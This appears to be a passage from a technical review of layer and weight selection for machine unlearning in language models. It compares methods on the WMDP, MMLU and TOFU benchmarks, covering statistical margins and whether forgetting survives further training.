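Many of the differences between selection methods on WMDP are only a point or two, so it matters how much of this could be chance. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

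$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this. For two models whose mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. But both models answer the same questions, and two edited versions of one model will tend to fail on the same ones. Let $d$ be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and $\delta$ the difference between their scores. Then

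$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

The next table gives the resulting 95% margins in percentage points for scores near 30% on WMDP and 55% on MMLU. The margins in the last column hold if $d$ is 10% and the difference is small.

| Test | Questions | One score | Difference, unrelated mistakes | Difference, $d$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
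| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The published tables give total scores but not $d$, so the correct margin of error is uncertain. On biology, a four-point gap probably exceeds sampling error, and a one-point gap probably doesn't. Whether a two- or three-point gap does depends on how often the models disagree.

MMLU's overall score is precise, but its virology and college biology scores are less so because they rest on only 166 and 144 questions. After RMU, the model answered 44 fewer virology questions correctly, a drop far larger than chance would produce. Zephyr's college biology score fell from 68.1% to 63.2%, but that is only seven questions and could easily be chance. MMLU can therefore detect only large losses in the subjects closest to the forget set.

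Scores also vary for reasons other than sampling error. Li and colleagues report 63.7% on biology for the unedited Zephyr-7B, while a later paper reports 64.7%, a difference of about a dozen questions. Small differences in prompts or evaluation software could explain it. Dang and colleagues ran RMU again with the same read layer, target length and retain weight, and got 28.8% on biology, compared with the original 31.2%. That 2.4-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 1.7 points between runs, though one pair of results is a poor basis for an estimate. Most of the comparisons below report a single figure for each method, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

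### Adaptive RMU and the deeper layers

Dang and colleagues tested how a fixed target length affects the search for a read layer. They ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every read layer from 3 to 31, keeping the target length at $c = 6.5$ and editing the read layer and the two below it. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10, where activations on forget texts were initially shorter than 6.5, and failed at layers 11 to 31, where they were initially longer.

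The loss itself suggests a reason. To reach the target at token $t$, the edited MLPs have to add the vector

$$c\,u - h^{(\ell)}(t)$$

to the residual stream. Suppose $h^{(\ell)}(t)$ has length 2. The required vector is then within 18 degrees of $u$ for every token, so the MLPs only need to recognise hazardous text and write roughly the same thing each time. If $h^{(\ell)}(t)$ has length 20, the required vector is within 19 degrees of $-h^{(\ell)}(t)$, which differs from token to token. The MLPs would have to erase almost everything that the earlier layers wrote, and do so only on hazardous text, while the retain term heavily penalises any change on other text. That is a much harder task for three layers.

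Adaptive RMU makes the target $\beta$ times as long as each text's original activation, so the required vector points mostly along $u$ at every layer. Dang and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 2 to 10 and reported results for 5.

On average, Adaptive RMU lowered biology scores by 13.1% more than RMU at layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6% more at layers 11 to 31. For cybersecurity, the figures are 3.6% and 9.6%. Dang and colleagues report overall improvements of 14.3% for biology and 6.6% for cybersecurity, but these averages give the two groups equal weight even though one has 8 layers and the other has 21. Weighting every layer equally gives 14.9% and 7.9%.

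If these figures are percentage points, RMU's results were also uneven across the layers where it worked. Adaptive RMU is unlikely to have averaged much below the guessing rate of 25%, so its 13.1-point gain implies that RMU averaged about 37% or more over layers 3 to 10, compared with 28.8% at layer 7. A target length of 6.5 therefore suited layer 7 better than most of its neighbours. A search with this target would favour layer 7 even if another early layer could do as well with a different target.

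The adaptive target doesn't make all the deeper layers work well, though. If RMU had no effect at layers 11 to 31, biology accuracy would stay at 63.7%, and an improvement of 15.6 points would bring Adaptive RMU's average down to only 48.1%, still far above guessing. The average would be lower if RMU had some effect. The fixed target thus seems to explain part of RMU's failure at these layers, but perhaps not all of it. A single value of $\beta$ may also suit some layers better than others, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ still needs tuning by hand.

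They also claim that Adaptive RMU divides the tuning effort by the number of layers in the model. But they compare RMU with an unknown read layer to Adaptive RMU with a known one. If the read layer is already known, RMU also has only one length to tune. Adaptive RMU's advantage is that a good value of $\beta$ may carry over from one layer to the next, unlike a good value of $c$.

At layer 7, the two versions compare as follows:

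| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

The differences on biology and MMLU are larger than sampling error, even if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but the difference on cybersecurity is not. At layer 7, adaptive RMU removes more biology knowledge but also more general knowledge. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised $c$ in ordinary RMU, so the adaptive version may only be using a longer target at this layer. The evidence for adaptive RMU is stronger at the deeper layers, where the fixed target barely works.

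The choice of RMU target affects any test of a layer score. Suppose an activation score recommends layer 6 and a gradient score recommends layer 18. RMU with a fixed target of 6.5 would make the activation score look right regardless of what either layer contains. An adaptive target would make the comparison much fairer.

### Selecting attention heads and neurons

The WMDP results for gradient-based selection come from methods that choose parts smaller than a layer. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares SURE, which selects modules by the gradient norm of the forget loss, with the paper's own method, MAPE-Unlearn. The modules are attention heads and single MLP neurons, and both methods leave most of them frozen. In tests on smaller models, training 10% of the modules was enough.

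MAPE-Unlearn multiplies the output of each module $i$ by a number $m_i$, which is 1 in the original model and 0 if the module is switched off. It then uses derivatives to estimate how switching the module off would affect the loss. In the version for methods that aim to keep the retain loss low, the score of a module is

$$\sum_{x \in D_f} \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\, \hat{F}_i$$

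where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on forget text $x$ and $\hat{F}_i$ is an estimate from squared gradients of how sharply the retain loss would rise. Bao and colleagues derive a similar score for methods that raise the forget loss, and use it on WMDP. Finally, the method swaps modules in and out within each layer, to allow for the way they interact.

MAPE-Unlearn's score depends on both activations and gradients because the derivative $\partial \ell / \partial m_i$ is the dot product of an output and its back-propagated error, as is the weight-times-gradient score summed over a matrix. SURE uses the gradient norm alone. Among WMDP results, the comparison between the two methods probably comes closest to testing whether adding information about activations helps.

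Bao and colleagues used three losses to make Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. In this table, "all" means that training could change the whole model.

| Loss | Trained part | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64.7 | 44.5 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 26.8 | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| | SURE | 25.7 | 33.0 | 40.3 |
| | MAPE-Unlearn | 27.3 | 31.9 | 41.5 |
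| Gradient difference | All | 33.7 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| | SURE | 33.5 | 37.5 | 46.0 |
| | MAPE-Unlearn | 32.4 | 36.3 | 45.6 |
| NPO | All | 45.4 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| | SURE | 45.9 | 39.1 | 49.0 |
| | MAPE-Unlearn | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.3 |

The choice of loss affects scores far more than the choice of modules. Replacing gradient ascent with NPO raises the WMDP biology score by about 18 points and the MMLU score by about 8. With the same loss, the three choices of which modules to train differ by at most 1.6 points on any test.

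On biology, no difference between methods using the same loss exceeds even the smaller margin of 1.7 points. With NPO, both selection methods beat full training on cybersecurity by about 1.5 points, which would exceed the margin only if the models rarely disagree. The largest MMLU difference, 1.15 points, is between SURE and MAPE-Unlearn with gradient ascent. It almost exactly equals the margin for unrelated mistakes, so it is probably more than sampling error. But SURE also has a lower biology score, so it may only have traded slightly more general knowledge for more unlearning. One or two of the table's 27 such comparisons would also pass a 5% test by chance.

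With all three losses, MAPE-Unlearn has a lower average WMDP score and a slightly higher MMLU score than training the whole model. The gains are small, between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The paper prints 43.96% as the average WMDP score for ordinary NPO, but the two parts average 42.96%, so the table overstates the WMDP gain with NPO by a point. Results against SURE are mixed. SURE has the lower average WMDP score with gradient ascent and the higher MMLU score with gradient difference.

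A random selection of the same size would have made this easier to interpret, because training fewer modules may protect general knowledge a little whichever modules they are, as Lee and colleagues' results on TOFU suggest. RMU reached 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity in the same model and lost only one point of MMLU, whereas every method in this table lost at least nine. Much of that advantage presumably comes from RMU's loss and its retain term, and none of the selections came close to making up for it.

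Bao and colleagues also looked for the layers that matter most for unlearning, testing smaller models such as BERT, an older transformer for classifying text and answering questions. They found that no single layer stood out. The forget sets were 128 randomly chosen training examples with no shared topic, so there was little reason to expect one layer to matter for all of them. The result may not carry over to forget sets that share a topic, such as virology papers.

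Tian and Zhou also put multipliers on attention heads, but train them. Their method, ALMPU, freezes the model and gives each dimension of a head's output its own multiplier, starting close to 1. It then trains the multipliers so that the model predicts the hazardous texts better, with a penalty that keeps most of them near 1. ALMPU treats the heads whose multipliers moved furthest as the most important, and disturbs them during unlearning to make the forgetting more robust. It still applies RMU's loss at one read layer, and doesn't use the head scores to choose that layer. Tian and Zhou criticise RMU for choosing its layer by results, but they don't offer another way to choose it.

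### Selecting single weights

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, test the forget-to-retain ratio on WMDP, though for single weights rather than layers. They score each weight by dividing the size of its forget gradient by the size of its retain gradient plus a small constant. The constant is the 5th percentile of the absolute retain gradients, which keeps weights with retain gradients near zero from getting enormous scores.

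This selection is called GRI. A second version, GRIN, adds random noise to the selected weights before training. The stated reason is that a model already trained on both sets has small gradients, which slows unlearning. This saturation can also distort a ranking by gradient norm. But GRIN computes its scores before it adds the noise, so the noise may help the training without making the ranking more accurate.

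Anjarlekar and Pombra tested the selections on Zephyr-7B with NPO and the cybersecurity questions:

| Trained weights | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.5 |
| All | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Random | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| Largest forget gradient | 27.4 | 56.5 |
| WAGLE | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Highest ratio (GRI) | 28.0 | 57.0 |
| All, with noise | 27.5 | 57.4 |
| WAGLE, with noise | 29.0 | 56.8 |
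| Highest ratio, with noise (GRIN) | 26.0 | 57.7 |

This table includes both a random selection and full training, which most papers leave out. Without noise, selecting by the ratio gives almost the same results as training all the weights, and its differences from WAGLE and from the plain forget gradient are within sampling error, so dividing by the retain gradient brought no clear benefit here.

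The model forgot less with randomly selected layers than with layers selected by the ratio. Its WMDP accuracy was 34.0% against 28.0%, a gap well outside the 2.8-point margin. It also kept one point more on MMLU. With a higher learning rate or more steps, random selection might have reached 28% too, perhaps with the same MMLU loss as the ratio. On TOFU, random selection did as well as selection by scores when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each, but one pair of figures per selection isn't enough to tell whether the same would happen on WMDP.

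GRIN has the lowest cybersecurity score and keeps a higher MMLU score than every selection except random selection without noise. Its cybersecurity score is eight points lower than random selection's, which is more than sampling error would explain. But GRIN also adds noise, and the table has no random selection with noise, so the gap may not come from the selection alone. The closest control, training all the weights with noise, comes within 1.5 points of GRIN on cybersecurity and 0.3 points on MMLU. Without more information, these gaps are too small to show whether GRIN's selection helps, especially since a different draw of the noise could change the result. Noise also made WAGLE's cybersecurity score slightly worse, so it doesn't help every selection.

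The ratio did better on TOFU, where Anjarlekar and Pombra used a different loss that trains the model to decline questions. They measured how often key facts from the correct answers appeared in the model's replies. With the ratio, these facts appeared in 93.3% of cases on the retain set, compared with 86.6% for a random selection and 87.0% for full training. On the forget set, they appeared in 1.6% of cases, the lowest figure among the four selections without noise. This is one of the few results in which a gradient score clearly beats a random choice of weights on both forgetting and retention. It conflicts with Lee and colleagues' findings, perhaps because the loss was different, or because selecting single weights is more precise than selecting value vectors.

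Anjarlekar and Pombra say their forget set is the WMDP-Cyber dataset, which they describe as multiple-choice questions. If they trained on those questions, rather than on the documents that Li and colleagues collected for unlearning, the low scores may partly reflect the model learning to avoid those particular answers. All the methods in the table would share this advantage, so it wouldn't necessarily affect their ranking. It could help explain why NPO on all the weights lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.2% here but only to 40.5% in the experiments of Bao and colleagues. The two papers' MMLU scores also differ by eight points. Both used the same model and nominally the same loss, so differences in data and settings can matter much more than which weights are selected.

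Computing the ratios took about 7% as long as ten passes of unlearning, consistent with the estimate above that scoring is a small part of the total computation. On TOFU, the ratio selected a larger share of weights from the MLPs than from attention. Counting the selected weights in each layer would rank the layers without computing any new scores.

### A matched experiment

None of these WMDP studies compares an activation score with a gradient score while keeping everything else the same. RMU's layer comes from a search, Adaptive RMU changes the target, and MAPE-Unlearn and GRIN select parts of layers. Lee and colleagues come closest, but they used TOFU and selected value vectors from across the whole model.

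A direct test on whole layers would be fairly simple to run:

1. Take Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology and cybersecurity texts, with Wikitext as the retain set. Compute the activation ratio and the gradient ratio for every layer from the same sample of texts.
2. Let each score choose three layers, and train only their MLPs. Every selection then has the same number of trainable weights.
3. Add four kinds of control: all the layers, RMU's usual layers 5 to 7, three layers chosen at random, and three random layers at depths close to those that each score chose.
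4. Use one loss throughout, such as NPO with ordinary training on the retain set, which can change any layer.
5. Try the same 15 combinations of learning rate and retain weight for every selection, including each random one. Choose the settings on half of the questions, report results on the other half, then swap the halves so that every question counts once.
6. Compare the selections at equal damage, for example by the lowest WMDP score that each can reach while losing no more than one point on MMLU.

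The depth-matched random layers are the most important control. Suppose the gradient ratio is highest for layers 14, 17 and 20, and editing them works better than editing three random layers from anywhere in the model. The reason may only be that middle layers work well with this loss. If editing them also works better than editing layers 13, 16 and 21, the score must contain information about individual layers. FOM-UL's experiment on TOFU lacked this control.

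Equal tuning matters because different layer selections can require very different learning rates, as they did in Lee and colleagues' experiments. If all selections share one rate, a model edited at randomly selected layers could seem to forget less, as may have happened in Anjarlekar and Pombra's table.

The benchmark is large enough to detect moderate effects. Suppose that two selections disagree on 20% of the questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the difference has to be about

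$$2.8 \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{n}}$$

The margin of error on the difference between two WMDP scores is 3.5 points for biology alone and 2.2 points for biology and cybersecurity together. Variation between training runs adds to this, so each layer selection needs several runs with different random seeds. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, five runs per selection would leave a margin of about two points on the difference between two averages. If two selections differ by less than that, the choice between them hardly matters in practice.

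Five random selections of each kind would bring the total to 19 selections and 285 tuning runs, plus a few dozen repeats. KUDA's unlearning steps took about 18 minutes on Zephyr-7B. At that speed, the whole experiment would take roughly 95 hours, not counting evaluations. The full-model runs would take somewhat longer.

A second version should use Adaptive RMU. Each score would choose the read layer, and the edits would be confined to that layer and the two below it. The gradient score would still have to come from the ordinary prediction loss, because RMU's loss can't compare read layers. The activation score might do better than the gradient score in this version and worse in the first, since RMU depends on differences between activations while NPO depends on the output. Running both versions would show whether one score is better in general or each suits a different kind of loss.

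## Whether the choice of layers makes forgetting last

A low WMDP score straight after unlearning can't show whether the knowledge is gone from the weights or only kept from reaching the output. After RMU on Zephyr-7B, any hazardous knowledge stored in the 29 unedited layers is still there, and the score stays low only as long as the three edited layers keep scrambling the residual stream. Researchers have partly recovered knowledge that RMU suppressed, for example in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*.

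To check for hidden knowledge, researchers train the unlearned model further and see whether its score rises on questions whose answers were not in the new training data. If it does, the answers must have come from the weights. In *LACUNA*, the models edited only where the knowledge was actually stored leaked the least after this training, but they had also forgotten the most before it.

That would suggest finding where the knowledge is stored and editing only there. *FIT to Forget* (2026) warns, by contrast, that knowledge may be spread over many layers, and that editing too few of them may leave it recoverable.

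### Taking the cover away

Guo and colleagues presented their method, KUnBR, at the AAAI conference in 2026. They use the term "cover layers" for layers that unlearning has changed so that they mask knowledge stored elsewhere. KUnBR tries to get past them in five steps:

1. Unlearn with gradient difference across the whole model, as a warm-up.
2. Score every layer for "knowledge density".
3. Group neighbouring layers into blocks, add up their scores and choose the highest blocks, leaving out any that contain the last two layers.
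4. Copy one chosen block from the partly unlearned model into the original model, freeze everything else and run gradient difference again.
5. Put the block back into the partly unlearned model and move on to the next one.

Despite its name, knowledge density is a gradient score:

$$K(l) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\, \big\| \nabla_{\theta^{(l)}} \mathcal{L}(x,y) \big\|_1$$

The subscript 1 means that the score adds up the absolute values of the derivatives instead of taking the vector's length. It averages over single examples, so gradients from different examples can't cancel. Like SURE's score and unlike the forget-to-retain ratio, it ignores the retain set. Guo and colleagues read a high score as a sign of much stored knowledge, except in the last two layers, where they attribute a surge in the score to the layers' part in producing the output. If they are right about the surge, a large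 gradient in other layers can also have a cause other than stored knowledge.

The three-matrix model shows why re-insertion might work. Suppose the fact is the change $\Delta$ in the middle matrix, and the outer two matrices are invertible. With both outer matrices frozen in their original state, training can restore the old output only by removing $\Delta$ from the middle matrix. But if KUnBR re-inserts the last matrix instead, training will turn it into $W_3'$, which cancels the effect of $\Delta$ on the output but leaves $\Delta$ in place. Re-insertion at the wrong layer therefore covers the fact instead of removing it, which is the outcome re-insertion was meant to avoid. In principle, the choice of layers thus matters more for KUnBR than for ordinary unlearning.

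The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a version of WMDP without duplicate questions. The model scored 65.6% at the start. The further training used part of the forget set, and the scores come from a separate part.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.2 | 66.8 |
| Gradient difference | 30.5 | 62.4 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.9 |
| Training on wrong answers | 26.2 | 52.2 |
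| NPO | 35.6 | 58.4 |
| KUnBR | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| KUnBR without the warm-up | 29.9 | 56.6 |

Most of these scores are multiples of 1/157, so the test probably has 157 questions, which would give each score a margin of error of about 8 points. KUnBR's lead is much larger than that. KUnBR also kept the model's score on a reasoning test at 40.2, the same as gradient difference, while NPO and training on wrong answers cut it to 5.9 and 1.2. On Zephyr-7B, KUnBR's score rose from 23.6% to 42.7%, compared with 47.8% for the best alternative. That 5-point difference could be due to chance.

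KUnBR uses the ordinary gradient difference loss throughout, so its gain does not come from a new loss. The gain may not come from the density score either. The ablation without re-insertion is gradient difference on the whole model, which removes the choice of blocks, the re-insertion and the extra training together, so it cannot separate their effects. Guo and colleagues compared choosing blocks by density with choosing them near the input, near the output or evenly, and density gave the most forgetting. But they show this comparison only for accuracy during unlearning, not after further training.

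Their test of different block sizes, on another forget set, gives some reason to doubt that choosing blocks by density makes forgetting last. Splitting the 32 layers into four blocks and excluding the last leaves three eligible. Re-inserting the best block gave 25.9% after further training, re-inserting the best two gave 45.6%, and re-inserting three gave 25.9% again. Re-inserting three presumably uses every eligible block, so density plays no part in the choice, yet the result matches that of the single best block. Their experiments lack a control that re-inserts randomly chosen blocks and tests the model after further training.

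### The places that forget fastest

ALMPU, Tian and Zhou's method, disturbs the model by adding a small learned vector to the output of each attention head it has selected. It trains these vectors to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text, and alternates this step with training on RMU's loss. The idea is that if the forgetting withstands these disturbances, it will also withstand later training.

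Zephyr-7B scored 64.6% on WMDP biology before unlearning. RMU lowered the score to 29.1%, but a little further training on the forget texts raised it to 48.4%, and the most that Tian and Zhou tried raised it to 63.9%. With ALMPU, the same further training raised the score from 29.9% to 33.3% and then 57.8%, so ALMPU delayed the return of the knowledge considerably but did not prevent it. Some of the rise may be new learning, because the forget texts cover the same material as the questions. When the further training used Wikipedia text instead, ALMPU did no better than RMU, and both stayed near 32%. Tian and Zhou do not report MMLU scores, so the effect on general knowledge is unknown.

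Two ablations keep ALMPU's losses and change only which heads it disturbs. Tian and Zhou report 100 minus accuracy, but the table shows accuracy, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Heads disturbed | Before further training | After a moderate amount | After the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned selection (ALMPU) | 29.9 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Random quarter | 30.8 | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| Random half | 32.2 | 51.1 | 59.9 |
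| Random three quarters | 35.7 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| All heads in RMU's layer | 36.1 | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| Early layers | 34.9 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Middle layers | 31.8 | 50.2 | 60.8 |
| Late layers | 30.6 | 58.5 | 63.6 |
| All layers | 35.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 |

Forgetting lasted better with the learned selection of heads than with a random quarter of them, by more than sampling error. Disturbing every head in the layer made forgetting last about as well as the learned selection did, or very slightly better, but removed less knowledge at first. So the selection mainly improves immediate forgetting, and much of the durability seems to come from the disturbance itself.

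The rows for early, middle and late layers are a rare comparison of depths after further training. Late layers had the lowest WMDP score of the three straight after unlearning but the highest after further training, so choosing a depth by the first score would have meant picking the one where forgetting lasted worst.

This may be because disturbing heads above RMU's read layer can't affect its loss, and so can't change the edit. The late-layer version ended at 63.6%, almost the same as plain RMU. Tian and Zhou also write that the weight updates leave out the disturbances, in which case no disturbance at any depth could affect the weights. This description can't be complete if the method works for the reason they give, and it makes the depth results harder to interpret.

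### Why the gate matters

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, compared types of weight matrix instead of depths. They unlearned Python code from three small models (14 million to one billion weights), trained each model on the code again, and measured how badly the model still predicted the code. The best target was the gate projection in the two Llama-type models and the first MLP matrix in the third, whose MLPs have no gate. Editing the down-projections or the query and key matrices of attention harmed performance on other text so much that it was better not to edit them.

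Their explanation is that only these matrices can switch an MLP neuron off. In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ adds

$$\phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

to the stream, where $g_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its weights in the gate, up- and down-projections and $\phi$ is the activation function. With $\delta$ for the back-propagated error, the gradients are

$$\nabla_{v_i} = \phi(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)\,\delta, \qquad \nabla_{u_i} = \phi(g_i \cdot x)(\delta \cdot v_i)\,x, \qquad \nabla_{g_i} = \phi'(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)(\delta \cdot v_i)\,x$$

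If unlearning sets $v_i$ to zero, the neuron stops contributing to the output, but the gradient of $v_i$ does not vanish, so further training can restore it. The same is true of $u_i$. If unlearning instead pushes $g_i \cdot x$ far below zero, $\phi$ and its slope both nearly vanish, and so do all three gradients. Further training can then restore the neuron only by changing earlier layers, which changes $x$. This protection is partial because the smooth activation functions in Llama models never become exactly flat.

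The finding casts some doubt on editing only down-projections, as KUDA and LUNAR do, though those methods were developed on much larger models and with different losses. The comparison also doesn't show which layers to edit, because it covers each type of matrix across the whole network.

The choice of matrix isn't MUDMAN's main source of durability either. The method trains a copy of the model to relearn the forget set and takes its unlearning gradients from that copy. It rescales these gradients and, in a step called disruption masking, applies them only to weights where they have the same sign as the retain gradient. Its reported improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against relearning, is 40% on all the tasks together. In tests that edited only the first MLP matrices and removed one component at a time, masking accounted for most of that improvement. Masking also selects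 what to edit, but it selects individual weights and changes the selection at every step.

In their experiments, removing the neurons that were most active on the forget set and least active on the retain set worked worse than using gradients. Scoring individual weights by the activations on either side of them worked far better than removing whole neurons, but still not as well as gradients. Computing the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, and reusing it worked about as well as the full method at first, but fell behind as the gradient went out of date. A layer ranking computed before unlearning may go out of date in the same way.

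### Large gradients can be the easiest to undo

A single weight can serve many unrelated features at once. Xiao, Mo and colleagues, in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, argue that this limits any score that looks for weights important only to the forget set, and they work with directions in activation space instead. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, do something similar with gradients. Their method edits every MLP matrix in the model, so it makes no choice of layers. It chooses directions inside each matrix:

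1. Train a temporary adapter on the forget set, to bring out knowledge the model doesn't readily show.
2. Add up the forget gradient $G$ of each matrix over the whole forget set.
3. Split $G$ into directions ordered by size, $G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$ (the singular value decomposition, in which $u_i$ and $v_i$ are now just unit vectors).
4. Shrink the largest $k$ directions, usually 512, by replacing each $\sigma_i$ with $\sigma_k^2/\sigma_i$.
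5. Discard the adapter and change the weights in a single step along what remains.

If $\sigma_k = 1$, a direction of size 10 shrinks to 0.1, so the strongest directions become the weakest. This conflicts with the reasoning behind gradient norms, because the largest directions dominate a matrix's squared gradient norm, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$. Suppose matrix A has directions of sizes 10, 1 and 1, and matrix B has directions of sizes 5, 4 and 4. A has the larger norm, 10.1 against 7.5. Without the largest direction in each, A's norm is 1.4 and B's is 5.7.

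Sondej and colleagues give two reasons to avoid editing the largest directions. First, these directions carry much of the activity on harmless text, so editing them does more damage. Second, further training on related text mostly moves the weights along them, so it easily reverses an edit made there. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 34% of the change from such training (within the directions they analysed) fell in the top 50. The share was 33 to 41% for the baseline unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

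They also describe the small directions as the ones specific to the forget set, but their measurements do not support this. The top ten directions hold 19.3% of the variance on forget texts and 4.5% on retain texts, a ratio of 4.3. Directions 300 to 400 hold 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. Selecting directions by this ratio would therefore favour the ones that RepSelect suppresses. The small directions are distinctive because each one matters so little to harmless text. A top-ten direction holds about twelve times as much of the retain variance as one of directions 300 to 400, so an edit along the small directions can go much further before it does noticeable damage.

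The experiments cover three models and five forget sets. Every method was stopped once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a fixed small amount, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The measure is the average per-token probability of the correct answer on held-out questions. For WMDP biology on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 16.0% in the original model, 13.7% after NPO and 2.0% after RepSelect. After further training, these rose to 16.8%, 14.8% and 3.8%. MMLU fell only from 64.0% to 63.8%. Rounding to 4 bits, the main concern in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, restored none of the forgotten knowledge.

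In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, the reduction that remained after further training was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best baseline. The baselines included gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. On WMDP, though, most of RepSelect's lead existed before any further training, because NPO had produced hardly any forgetting within the limit. Descriptions of animal abuse are a better test of durability because some baselines initially matched RepSelect on them. Further training then completely reversed those baselines' reductions, while RepSelect stayed about 13% below the unedited model.

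An ablation in RepSelect separates the effect of where the edit is made from the effect of the loss. Without step 4, the method is plain gradient ascent on the same matrices, and it failed to unlearn within the permitted damage. The gain therefore comes from the choice of directions rather than the loss, which is one of the oldest in the field. In another test, Sondej and colleagues confined the edit to one band of directions at a time. Editing the smaller directions produced more forgetting, and less of the forgotten knowledge came back. On animal abuse with Qwen3.5-9B, however, editing the larger directions produced more forgetting at first, but more of it was later reversed, much like with the late layers in ALMPU.

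### Weights that later training leaves alone

The best argument for activation scores as a guide to lasting forgetting comes from Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*. For one token, the gradient of weight $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i h_j$, so training can't move a weight whose input is zero. If an input is active on hazardous texts and silent on harmless ones, further training on harmless texts will leave its weights alone, and an edit there should survive. Chen and colleagues score each weight by

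$$|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}$$

where $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ are the sizes of input $j$ on the forget and retain sets. This is the activation ratio for one input, multiplied by the size of the weight. Their method, FRP, sets high-scoring weights to zero, with optional adjustments for the retain set and for weight size.

FRP was tested on WMDP cybersecurity with Qwen2.5-14B, and the further training used only retain texts. Selective pruning is the neuron-level method from *Dissecting Language Models*.

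| Method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after further training | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Selective pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| FRP | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

Both pruning methods kept all of their forgetting, as the argument implies, but FRP lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points. The argument is weaker when the further training includes forget texts, because these activate the silent inputs again. Even then, FRP's forgetting lasted best on TOFU, but the model again became less useful in general.

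These results do not separate the effect of the score from the effect of pruning. Setting weights to zero changes the model far more than RMU does. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights and then training the model further would show how much the selection adds. FRP also removes the same share of weights from every row of every matrix it edits, so a preference for particular layers cannot explain why its forgetting lasts.
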